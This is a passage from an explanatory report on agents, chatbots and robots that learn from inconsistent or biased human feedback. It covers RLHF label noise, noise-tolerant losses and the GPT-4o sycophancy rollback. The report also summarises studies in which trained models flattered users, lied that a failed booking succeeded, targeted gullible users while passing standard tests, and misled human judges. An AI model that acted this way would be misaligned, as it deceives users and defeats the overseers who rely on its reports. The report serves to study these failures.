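This success depended on information from outside the choices. The method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which the judge was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 examples with known answers for each kind of bias to correct the judge where it tended to be wrong, and used more such examples to choose s and t.

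Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it could be paternalistic to let a language model decide which of a person's stated preferences are real. They respond that they do so only where decades of psychological experiments show that people reason badly. That defence is strong for the Linda question, which has a provably correct answer, but much weaker for the grandmother, because no experiment can show whether this owner ought to want her in the house after dark. A judge could flag the evening refusals because they contradict the owner's own instruction, but it would be assuming that the instruction expresses what the owner really wants. And if the owner has refused her every evening, the log contains no evening approvals for the agent to trust more.

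## How does this compare with learning from human feedback in language models and robots?

Companies that train language models and researchers who teach robots also rely on feedback from people who are sometimes inconsistent, biased or wrong. They have far more data than any household, so their results are useful evidence of how such errors affect learning. But people who judge a chatbot's answers or supervise a robot are in a different position from an owner reading a log, so some of the results may not apply to owners.

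The usual method for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a *labeller*, picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on many of these choices, so that it can give any answer a score.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a limit on how far it can move from its original behaviour.

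The reward model usually assumes that labellers choose between answers A and B, with scores r_A and r_B, according to this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Training searches for the scores that make the labellers' choices most probable. If 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, A's score ends up ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above B's. If 90% prefer A, the gap is 2.2. This is the noisy-choice model with b set to 1, and it has the same weakness that an answer gets the higher score if most labellers wrongly prefer it.

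The third step can then turn a slight preference into near certainty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about ideal training:

new chance of an answer ∝ original chance × exp(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. If the model originally agreed half the time, it agrees 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. As β rises from 1, the model goes from matching how often labellers prefer each answer to always giving the majority's answer, as a lock agent does.

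The result also depends on how often the model originally agreed with the false belief. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at β = 5, so a low initial rate gives some protection against labellers' mistakes.

### Where RLHF differs from an agreement reward

The home access agent learns from one owner, or a few in the same family, while a reward model pools the choices of many labellers. Pooling means that one labeller's quirks have little effect on the scores, but it also erases unusual preferences, which an agent with a single owner ought to respect.

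Another difference is that RLHF learns from comparisons, while the lock agent learns from the owner's decisions. An owner who marks a permit as wrong is saying that the door should have stayed shut. A comparison only shows which answer the labeller prefers, and the labeller may think both are terrible.

The largest difference is that a lock agent can only permit or deny, while a language model can write an endless variety of answers. The owner can judge either of the lock agent's decisions directly, but most of the language model's possible answers are unlike anything the labellers saw, so the reward model has to estimate their scores. Hard training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. When a lock agent learns something wrong, the error is usually in the owner's marks, but a language model can also exploit reward model errors that did not come from the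 labellers.

### How often labellers disagree

Even expert labellers often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 comparisons. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

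The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That limit is probably too low, for the same reason that an agent can match its owner's answers more often than those answers match each other. When the experts split two to one, the majority answer still matches two of the three labels, so a model that always gave the majority answer would match about 86% of all the labels.

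Agreement also depends on the number of options. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three labellers chose from four options. All three agreed on 39% of the items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random guessing would have produced full agreement on only 6%. In *TaP* (2025), a project to generate preference data automatically, human labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time.

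People agree less about HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used public dataset of 160,800 training comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their labellers about 63% of the time. Wu also recruited 50 people, who agreed with the dataset's labels 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Labellers' disagreement rate differs from their error rate. If two people each pick the better answer 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so an agreement rate of 63% fits an error rate of about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noise. Two labellers with an error rate that high would agree only 52% of the time, so the estimate probably includes cases where people want different things.

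Wu's participants were also poor at remembering their own choices. Each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked, and they had to explain why it was better. Participants didn't object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

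People had to rely on memory because the page did not show the two answers side by side, and they had no personal stake in the texts. An owner would probably notice if the log wrongly recorded that they had let a stranger in. They might not notice a wrong entry for a routine request from days earlier, and they could sincerely give reasons for a mark they never made.

Language models used as labellers agree with each other more than human labellers do. The models in *TaP* agreed more than 90% of the time, but they could all share the same mistake. Language models also often change their choice when challenged. When Wu told 13 models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

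### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers measure the effect of wrong labels by reversing a known share of a dataset's labels and training on the result. Wu did this with HH-RLHF, reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random and training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, it still picked the labellers' preferred answer more than 61% of the time. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. In the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger one, when about 33% were.

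The arithmetic of random flips explains most of this. If labellers prefer an answer with probability p, and a share s of the labels is then reversed, the preferred answer wins with probability:

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

If people prefer the better answer with probability p = 0.9 and a share s = 0.3 of the labels are flipped at random, the better answer wins 66% of the recorded comparisons. It still ranks first, but the gap between the scores falls from 2.2 to 0.66. As with an owner's occasional slips, the majority stays right as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

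A smaller gap is not always harmful. Halving every score has the same effect as halving β, and a developer can make up for that by training harder. It matters more if the model starts to rank answers differently. With 10% of labels reversed, the model's choice changed on 11% of the test pairs, and with 30% reversed, it changed on 20%. The model also relied more on length, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

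Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs, as random reversals are. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as the 44% when half of all the labels were reversed at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its choice on 23%. People contradict themselves most on close cases, as in the kidney experiments, so random reversals probably make human error look less harmful than it is.

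Wu also used the reward models to choose answers, with a method called *best-of-N*. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote up to 64 answers and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. When half the labels had been reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. Yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. Another reward model, trained on the original labels, judged the quality of the answers, so the experiment measures the harm from the added errors but not the harm from errors already in the dataset.

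*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience on a standard test of reward models, where guessing scores about 0.5. The model scored 0.843 with clean labels, 0.757 when half of them were random and 0.532 when all of them were. A random label is still correct about half the time, so making half the labels random is closer to reversing a quarter of them.

Wrong labels seem to do more harm when the model trains directly on an answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained language models on problems with checkable answers, some of which they had made wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The loss was measurable at 20–30%, and no level was safe. One likely reason is that the key has only one answer for each problem. If that answer is wrong, the model is trained on the same error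 every time it tries the problem, with no correct labels to outweigh it. A household request that comes up once a year raises much the same problem, because the owner makes few other decisions that could correct a wrong one.

### A training loss that expects mistakes

A developer who knows that some labels are wrong can build this into the training. The *loss* in this case is a penalty that training tries to make as small as possible. Let d be the score of the answer the labeller chose minus the score of the other, and let σ(d) stand for 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. The ordinary loss for one comparison is:

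−ln σ(d)

Now suppose that a label has a probability e of being the reverse of what the labeller really preferred. The recorded choice can come about in two ways, through a true preference and no flip or through the opposite preference and a flip, so the loss becomes:

−ln[(1 − e) × σ(d) + e × σ(−d)]

Suppose the reward model is already confident that the labeller chose the worse answer, with d = −5. The ordinary loss is 5.0 and keeps growing as the model becomes more confident, so one careless label can change the scores a lot. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.6, which is about its maximum, and the label's effect on the scores is about 50 times weaker. In effect, the model treats a label that contradicts everything else it has learned as a probable mistake, much as policy shaping treats a stray disapproval.

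*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) refines this by estimating a separate e for each comparison from the prompt's content and how the two answers relate. This fits human error better than one fixed rate because people make more mistakes on close or complicated cases.

The method still can't distinguish a slip from an unusual preference, so the corrected loss will largely ignore labellers with rare but sincere tastes as well as careless ones. It also fails if labellers are usually wrong about some kind of case, because the few correct labels then look like the slips. Results with answer keys are also discouraging. *Noisy Data is Destructive* tested improved algorithms with half the keys wrong. None beat the ordinary algorithm by more than two percentage points on every benchmark, and all did worse than ordinary training on clean data.

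### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product came from errors that were all in the same direction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

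OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with changes to the model's memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

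Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, and none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

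The update reached everyone by Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was bound to miss the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, and training on the new signal had already pushed the model to earn much the same thing. Similarly, an agent that matches its owner's log in training will look just as good when tested on more of the same log.

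This explanation is OpenAI's own, written a week after the launch, and the company calls it an early assessment. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the ratings may have been harmful only in combination with the other changes.

Shapira and colleagues have since worked out when this kind of training makes sycophancy worse. When optimisation is weak, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse a false belief score higher, on average, than answers that correct it. To see how often that happens, they wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of N answers, increasing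 N increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

These reward models favoured the truth most of the time, and optimisation usually helped. In the other cases, optimisation made the model more likely to confirm a user's false belief.

Even if most labellers prefer agreement, it may not get a higher average score. Suppose labellers favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. Each of the nine pairs contributes a score gap of +0.41 and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average gap is slightly negative. A few strong objections can therefore outweigh many mild preferences. This can't happen in a lock agent with equal weights, because each mark in the log counts the same however strongly the owner feels.

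Shapira and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person is likely to share any misconception the prompt contains. They have not tested this. If they are right, an agent with a single owner is at greater risk of sycophancy, because the same person sets the rules and judges the results, with the same beliefs in both roles.

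### Answers that convince without being correct

Before the GPT-4o episode, two experiments from 2024 suggested that models could learn to win approval by misleading people, though one of them now looks doubtful.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot comparisons and one on judgements of this task.

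| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness. The trained models invented or selected evidence that sounded better, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people ran. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead, they improved at the task and misled people far less.

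Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They describe their own experimental evidence as partial, since they did not repeat everything. The table is still evidence that people accept wrong answers from a model that has learned to exploit a flawed reward, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

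In the other experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

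In a therapy-like setting, most simulated users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a few were gullible and gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change because nothing in them triggered the behaviour.

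The researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

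These results all depended on how the researchers had programmed the simulated users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead examined thumbs ratings that real users gave to conversations with Claude. It found that conversations which could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

When the harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings were well below average if people had acted on the distortion or adopted a distorted value judgement, but stayed above average if they had come to hold false beliefs. That makes sense because, unlike people who regret an action, those with a false belief don't know that anything went wrong. The comparison shows that the incentive exists outside simulations, but not that training on these ratings would make a model more harmful.

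*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased approval but reduced honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. But the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and true but misleading statements.

### Correcting a robot by hand

A person who sees a robot arm carrying a coffee cup too close to a laptop can push the arm away. Pushing the arm is easier than writing a rule, and it gives the robot more information than marking the movement right or wrong, because it also shows a better path.

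The robot describes each path by a few measurements, or *features*, such as the cup's distance from the laptop and its height above the table. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the path's value. It learns from a push by adjusting the weights so that the corrected path has a higher value than the path it had planned.

The corrected path only has to be better than the robot's plan, not the best possible. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, build on this with 876 corrections from 120 people. They treat each correction as a set of comparisons, like those in RLHF, and also use its timing. When a person steps in, the robot's behaviour had probably been getting worse just beforehand. One version of their method assumes a steady decline, and another assumes that the robot did well up to some point and then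 got worse.

Comparing the corrected path with the planned one was especially good for working out what the person wanted the robot to do, while the timing was good for predicting when people would step in. Using both worked well for both purposes, even with people the system had not learned from. An owner's log allows a similar comparison when the owner explains what should have happened, but a single yes-or-no decision has no record of the events leading up to it to learn from.

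Corrections mislead the robot when the person's reason for them isn't among the robot's features. Suppose the robot has no feature for babies, and a person pushes its arm sideways to keep hot coffee away from a baby asleep on the sofa. The new path happens to be further from a laptop, so the robot can explain the push only by raising the weight on distance from the laptop. The next day, with the laptop on the other side of the sofa, the robot steers away from it and carries the coffee over the baby. The person made no mistake, and more corrections of the same kind would make the robot more confident that it should avoid the laptop.

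This is another form of the dangerous dog problem. Wang and Fitzgerald cite earlier work by Andreea Bobu and colleagues in which the robot estimates how well its features can explain a correction. If they explain it poorly, the robot can at least avoid drawing a confident conclusion.

A person can also neglect a feature that the robot does represent. Someone steering a cup around a crowded desk may watch the laptop closely and forget about their own elbow. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this case. The robot checks how consistently the person handled each feature across several demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the features the person handled carefully and assumes nothing about the neglected ones. It then asks the person to choose between two paths that differ in a neglected feature, and tells them which feature to watch.

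In simulated tests with a robot arm, this method did up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing questions when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, the better-chosen questions and the explanations each helped significantly, and helped more together.

The robot could not have done this from behaviour alone. A person who ignores the distance to an apple because it doesn't matter looks the same as one who ignores the distance to an elbow because they are busy. Merker and colleagues got the missing information from outside the demonstrations, by using a language model to judge which features were relevant to the task. They also assumed that the robot's list of features included everything important, so their method would not have helped the baby.

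### Taking over from a robot

The supervisor of a self-driving car or a remotely operated robot may take the controls when something seems about to go wrong. The simplest way to learn from this is to copy what the supervisor does next and treat every moment without a takeover as approved.

A human supervisor can misjudge when to take over and can also drive badly after doing so. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, note that supervisors get tired and overlook danger, and that a slow network connection can delay their response. Supervisors may also take over too early when the car is near a hazard but handling it well. A person who can see that a robot is in trouble may not be good at driving it.

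Their method changes the person's role. A second program decides when to ask for a takeover, and the person says afterwards whether the request was sensible and whether their latest stretch of driving was better than the one before. The learning agent never copies the person's driving. It gets −1 for an action that leads straight to a takeover and 0 for everything else, so it learns to avoid situations that need one. If the second program were overcautious, the agent would still learn to be overcautious, so the person's judgement of the requests matters.

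Xue and colleagues prove that the person and agent together will do at least as well as the better of the two alone, minus an error term:

2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, the error term is 20,000ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted total is 100, so the guarantee is worthless unless ε is below 0.005.

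The experiments, on simulated walking robots and cars, are more persuasive. The method improved on earlier ones in safety and performance with supervisors of different skill levels, including real people with no experience of the tasks. However, it relies on people judging accurately after the event. That is reasonable for a stretch of driving they have just finished, but would be less so for an owner reviewing a log full of familiar names at the end of the day.

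### Which lessons apply to a single owner?

| | Access decisions | Language models | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | One owner, or a few members of a household | Many labellers, and users who rate their own conversations | The person working beside the robot or supervising it remotely |
| Typical error | Approving out of habit, or refusing too often in one kind of case | Wrong choices between similar answers, and a preference for agreement | Late or overcautious takeovers, and neglect of part of the task |
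| Can anyone check the outcome? | Sometimes, as with a theft, but often only the owner can say what was right | Usually for mathematics and code, rarely for advice or style | Usually for collisions and finished tasks, not for a person's comfort |
| Main failure | The agent makes the owner's usual mistake every time | The model learns to please or persuade its judges | The robot draws the wrong lesson from a correction |

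The results on random errors apply to requests that come up often. A household agent can tolerate a fair number of the owner's mistakes about the babysitter for the same reason that a reward model can tolerate reversed labels. A mistake about a rare request is more like the one wrong entry in the answer key. Noise-tolerant training is also harder to use at home, because a model needs many comparisons to learn which labels look unreliable, and an owner may mark only a few dozen decisions a month.

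The GPT-4o episode applies more directly because users were rating answers to their own questions, as an owner does. But OpenAI had expert testers who had doubts, hundreds of millions of users and an older version to return to, and it reversed the update within days. If one household's agent slowly adapts to its owner's bias, the owner has no reason to complain and nobody else is likely to notice.

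The risk of manipulation depends on what the agent can say to its owner. A lock that can only open or stay shut cannot flatter anyone, but an assistant that writes to its owner and learns from the replies, as in OpenClaw-RL, can. The risk is in some ways greater than with an ordinary chatbot. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most labellers share. An assistant with one owner can learn that person's particular weaknesses, and Williams and colleagues expect stronger effects when each user has a separate model.

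A system that learns from an owner's decisions has almost the same difficulty with missing features as robots do, and the difficulty may be greater in a home. A person who pushes a robot arm is usually reacting to something in the room, which a better camera might detect. But an owner may refuse a request because of a phone call that morning, which a door sensor would not have recorded.

Learning from a single owner has one advantage over learning from a crowd of labellers. When one labeller's choice differs from everyone else's, the developer can't easily tell whether it was a slip or a sincere preference, and either way it will have little effect on the reward model. An agent that only has to learn its owner's preferences has no reason to discount a choice the owner makes consistently just because other people would choose differently.

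## How can an agent be kept from repeating its owner's errors?

An agent that learns only from its owner's marks has nothing to check them against. Every remedy therefore adds something, such as a second answer from the owner, an estimate of how often the owner errs, other people's decisions, a fixed rule or an independent check. Each catches only some errors, and most take up the owner's time or block some things the owner was right to allow.

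### Asking when past decisions don't settle a case

The privacy assistant ARIEL compares each new request with earlier ones that differ from it in at most one respect, such as the recipient or the kind of data. A language model ranks the options for each respect, for instance kinds of data from less to more sensitive. An earlier approval counts towards approving a new request that is no more sensitive, and an earlier refusal counts towards refusing one that is no less sensitive. If the earlier judgements conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. If they tie, or none applies, it asks the owner.

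Flemings and colleagues tested this on surveys in which people had judged whether voice assistants and universities should share certain data. For each of 802 people, ARIEL used 60 answers to try to predict ten more. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, it passed 24% of the voice-assistant requests and 44% of the university requests back to the owner. On the voice-assistant requests it answered, its F-score for approvals was 87.2%, compared with 81.8% when Gemini read the same 60 answers and answered every request. But Gemini alone scored 87.0% on the requests that ARIEL answered, so nearly all the improvement came from choosing which requests to pass back. On the university requests that ARIEL answered, the logic also helped, and ARIEL scored 84.1% compared with 78.7% for Gemini alone.

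Asking the owner keeps the agent from guessing, but it does not remove mistakes already in the owner's history. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors and traced five to people who had contradicted themselves. One person had refused to share bank details for making transactions, then accepted the same sharing when no purpose was given. The researchers suggest that ARIEL could ask the owner whenever earlier judgements conflict. This would show the owner their inconsistent decisions, but they would have to answer more questions.

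Hedwig, the coding agent that learns when to consult its developer, scores each action on 13 properties, including the size of the change and the developer's past approvals and denials. Depending on the score, it proceeds silently, proceeds and mentions the action in a summary, or stops to ask. Shukla and colleagues tested it on 11 operations with invented records of a cautious and a permissive developer. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four operations. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, the model judged that no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four. The test is too small to show much more than that the method can work.

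A careless owner could also train Hedwig to stop asking. In the test, when at least 90% of a developer's recorded decisions were approvals, Hedwig inferred that the developer wanted fewer questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so most of them would probably reach that threshold, including those who approve without reading.

An agent that asks fewer questions might get more careful answers, since Anthropic's testers caught more of the dangerous commands early in a session than late. But even early on they caught only about 17%, so asking fewer questions would not be enough.

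In *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework*, Zhang and Fong (2024) measure the work of setting permissions by the number of questions someone must answer. In a system that already has n people and devices, a newcomer raises 2n + 1 questions for each kind of access: what it may do to each of the others, what each of them may do to it, and what it may do to itself. In a household of 12 people and devices, that is 25 questions. Zhang and Fong show that an administrator can avoid many of these questions by guessing which existing group the newcomer belongs to and fixing errors later. However, their model assumes that the source of the answers is never wrong and that every error is discovered before the next newcomer arrives. An owner who reports only one wrong permit in ten would leave most of the bad guesses uncorrected.

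### Asking the same question twice

An agent can measure inconsistency by repeating old requests without showing the earlier answer. If the owner is wrong with probability e, independently each time, two answers to the same request differ with probability r = 2e(1 − e). Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If the agent repeats 50 old requests and the owner changes nine answers, r is 0.18 and e is 0.1. An owner who is wrong 90% of the time would also change 18% of their answers, so the formula gives the lower figure only because we assume people are usually right. Repeating a question reveals slips but not a steady bias, because an owner who refuses the grandmother every evening would change nothing, and the formula would put their error rate on those requests at zero.

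An agent can learn more by asking the same question under different circumstances. An owner who gets nervous after dark might refuse to let the grandmother in when asked in the evening, but agree when asked at noon about the same evening visit. The difference shows the agent where the owner's decisions depend on something other than the request, although it doesn't prove that the noon answer is right.

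A changed answer can also mean that the owner has changed their mind, which is why Flemings and colleagues suggest occasionally asking owners to confirm a decision. Asking a third time some weeks later would help to distinguish a change of mind from a slip, because an owner who slips 10% of the time is unlikely to make the same slip twice. Repeated questions try the owner's patience, so the agent should save them for decisions with little other evidence behind them, such as the only one it has about the plumber. Another answer about the babysitter's afternoon walk would add almost nothing to the dozens it already has.

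### Correcting for known error rates

If the agent knows how often its owner makes each kind of mistake, it can adjust the reward to cancel them out. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a formula for doing this to a training loss, and the same algebra works for a reward. Let u be the share of requests the owner permits among those they should deny, and v the share they deny among those they should permit. Let r(permit) be the ordinary reward for the agent's answer if the owner permits, and r(deny) the reward if the owner denies. The corrected rewards are:

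owner permits: [(1 − u)·r(permit) − v·r(deny)] / (1 − u − v)

owner denies: [(1 − v)·r(deny) − u·r(permit)] / (1 − u − v)

Take an owner who approves out of habit, with u = 0.6 and v = 0.1. With ordinary rewards of +1 and −1, the corrected rewards are:

| | Owner permits | Owner denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent permits** | +1.67 | −5 |
| **Agent denies** | −1.67 | +5 |

Suppose the owner should deny a request but permits it 60% of the time. Without the correction, the agent's average reward for permitting it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the agent learns the owner's mistake. With the correction, the average is 0.6 × 1.67 − 0.4 × 5 = −1. For a request that the owner should permit, and does permit 90% of the time, the corrected average is 0.9 × 1.67 − 0.1 × 5 = 1. The corrected averages are the same as those the agent would get from an owner who never made mistakes.

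The correction in effect moves the threshold for permitting. This owner permits 60% of what they should deny and 90% of what they should permit. The agent now permits only what the owner permits more than 75% of the time, which is halfway between those rates. Natarajan and colleagues give the general threshold as (1 − v + u)/2, where u is the rate of wrong permits (here 60%) and v is the rate of wrong denials (here 10%). A household could get the same threshold by setting the penalty for a wrong permit to 5, so the formula also gives a principled way to choose the reward weights.

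The method can correct a mistake the owner makes most of the time, as long as u and v add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the owner permits good and bad requests equally often, so the marks contain no information about which requests are good.

The closer the sum is to 1, the more decisions the agent needs. By the formula used earlier for majorities, 67 decisions are enough to place a request on the right side of this owner's threshold 95% of the time. Ten are enough for an owner who makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time. If an owner approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did and refused 5% of safe ones, the agent would need about 810 decisions on each kind of command.

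Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods by reversing labels at random. In one test, accuracy was 90.8% with no labels reversed and still above 88% with 40% reversed. But both kinds of label were reversed at the same rate, so the method they used made no correction, and the result shows only that random errors average out. A better test reversed one kind of label at a rate of 30% and the other at 10%, on six real datasets. The corrected loss was the most accurate of five methods on four of the datasets, but fell 7 and 12 percentage points short of the best method on the other two.

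The formula also assumes that the error rates depend only on the correct answer. But an owner might wrongly deny 10% of good requests overall and refuse the grandmother every evening. After correcting for the 10%, the agent would still refuse her. Natarajan and colleagues leave errors that vary from case to case for future work.

### Where the error rates come from

An agent cannot work out its owner's error rates from the log alone. If an owner permits 60% of a certain kind of request, they may be wrongly permitting 60% of bad requests or wrongly denying 40% of good ones. To tell which, the agent needs some cases with known correct answers, such as decisions the owner has thought through carefully, or planted requests like the dangerous commands Anthropic used. Even with 50 planted requests, an estimated rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

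Some methods seem to avoid this requirement. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates that gave the best results on held-out noisy labels. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates each rate from the case where that label is least likely. An agent using this method still relies on a case with a known answer, but assumes without checking that one exists. In the house, if the owner permits at least 20% of every kind of request, including strangers at three in the morning, the method would set u at 20%. That makes sense if at least one kind of request should always be refused and the owner is equally careless about all of them. If everyone who uses the system is a trusted relative, the method will count permissions the owner meant to give as errors.

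Current evidence from language models suggests that correcting for wrong feedback brings modest gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews training in which an automatic checker, not a person, decides whether a model's answer is right. With real checkers, one correction improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Another, which estimated error rates from labelled examples, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics. When the wrong labels followed the model's own errors, however, a correction failed even when given the true error rates. Correction may also fail for an owner who tends to accept whatever the agent proposes, because this owner's mistakes follow the agent's too.

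### Using other people's decisions

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that chooses which of several people to ask. Each teacher follows the noisy-choice model with their own value of b, which the agent knows. The agent asks the teacher whose answer it expects to improve its estimates most.

An agent can often learn more from a less reliable teacher, because the teacher's rate of mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. Suppose option A is worth 0.2 more than option B. A teacher with b = 20, where a higher b means fewer mistakes, picks A 98% of the time. If A were worth 2 more, they would pick it practically every time, so the agent could barely tell the two cases apart. A teacher with b = 1 picks A 55% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, which is a much clearer difference. A lock agent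 mostly needs to know which answer is better, not by how much, so it would usually do best to ask the careful parent.

Barnett and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates converge on the true values if it asks enough questions. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) makes the approach more realistic by estimating each teacher's reliability and accounting for the cost of asking them. But the convergence proof assumes that every teacher's mistakes are random.

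If three relatives each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But if all three get nervous after dark, they will outvote the grandmother, and adding a fourth nervous relative won't help. An agent that judged people's reliability by how well they agreed would even conclude that the relatives were most reliable in the evening.

Majority voting can make a common mistake more frequent. One of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command 86.4% of the time, so a majority of three such testers would approve it 95% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Letting any one of the three block a command would stop 36% of dangerous commands, up from 13.6% with one tester. But if each tester also refused 5% of harmless commands, the group would block 14% of harmless commands.

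Other people's views are also a poor guide to a person's own preferences. In the tests by Flemings and colleagues, Gemini's F-score for approvals on the voice-assistant requests was 59.1% when it relied on general norms from the survey and 81.8% when it used the person's own earlier answers.

### Rules that the agent can never override

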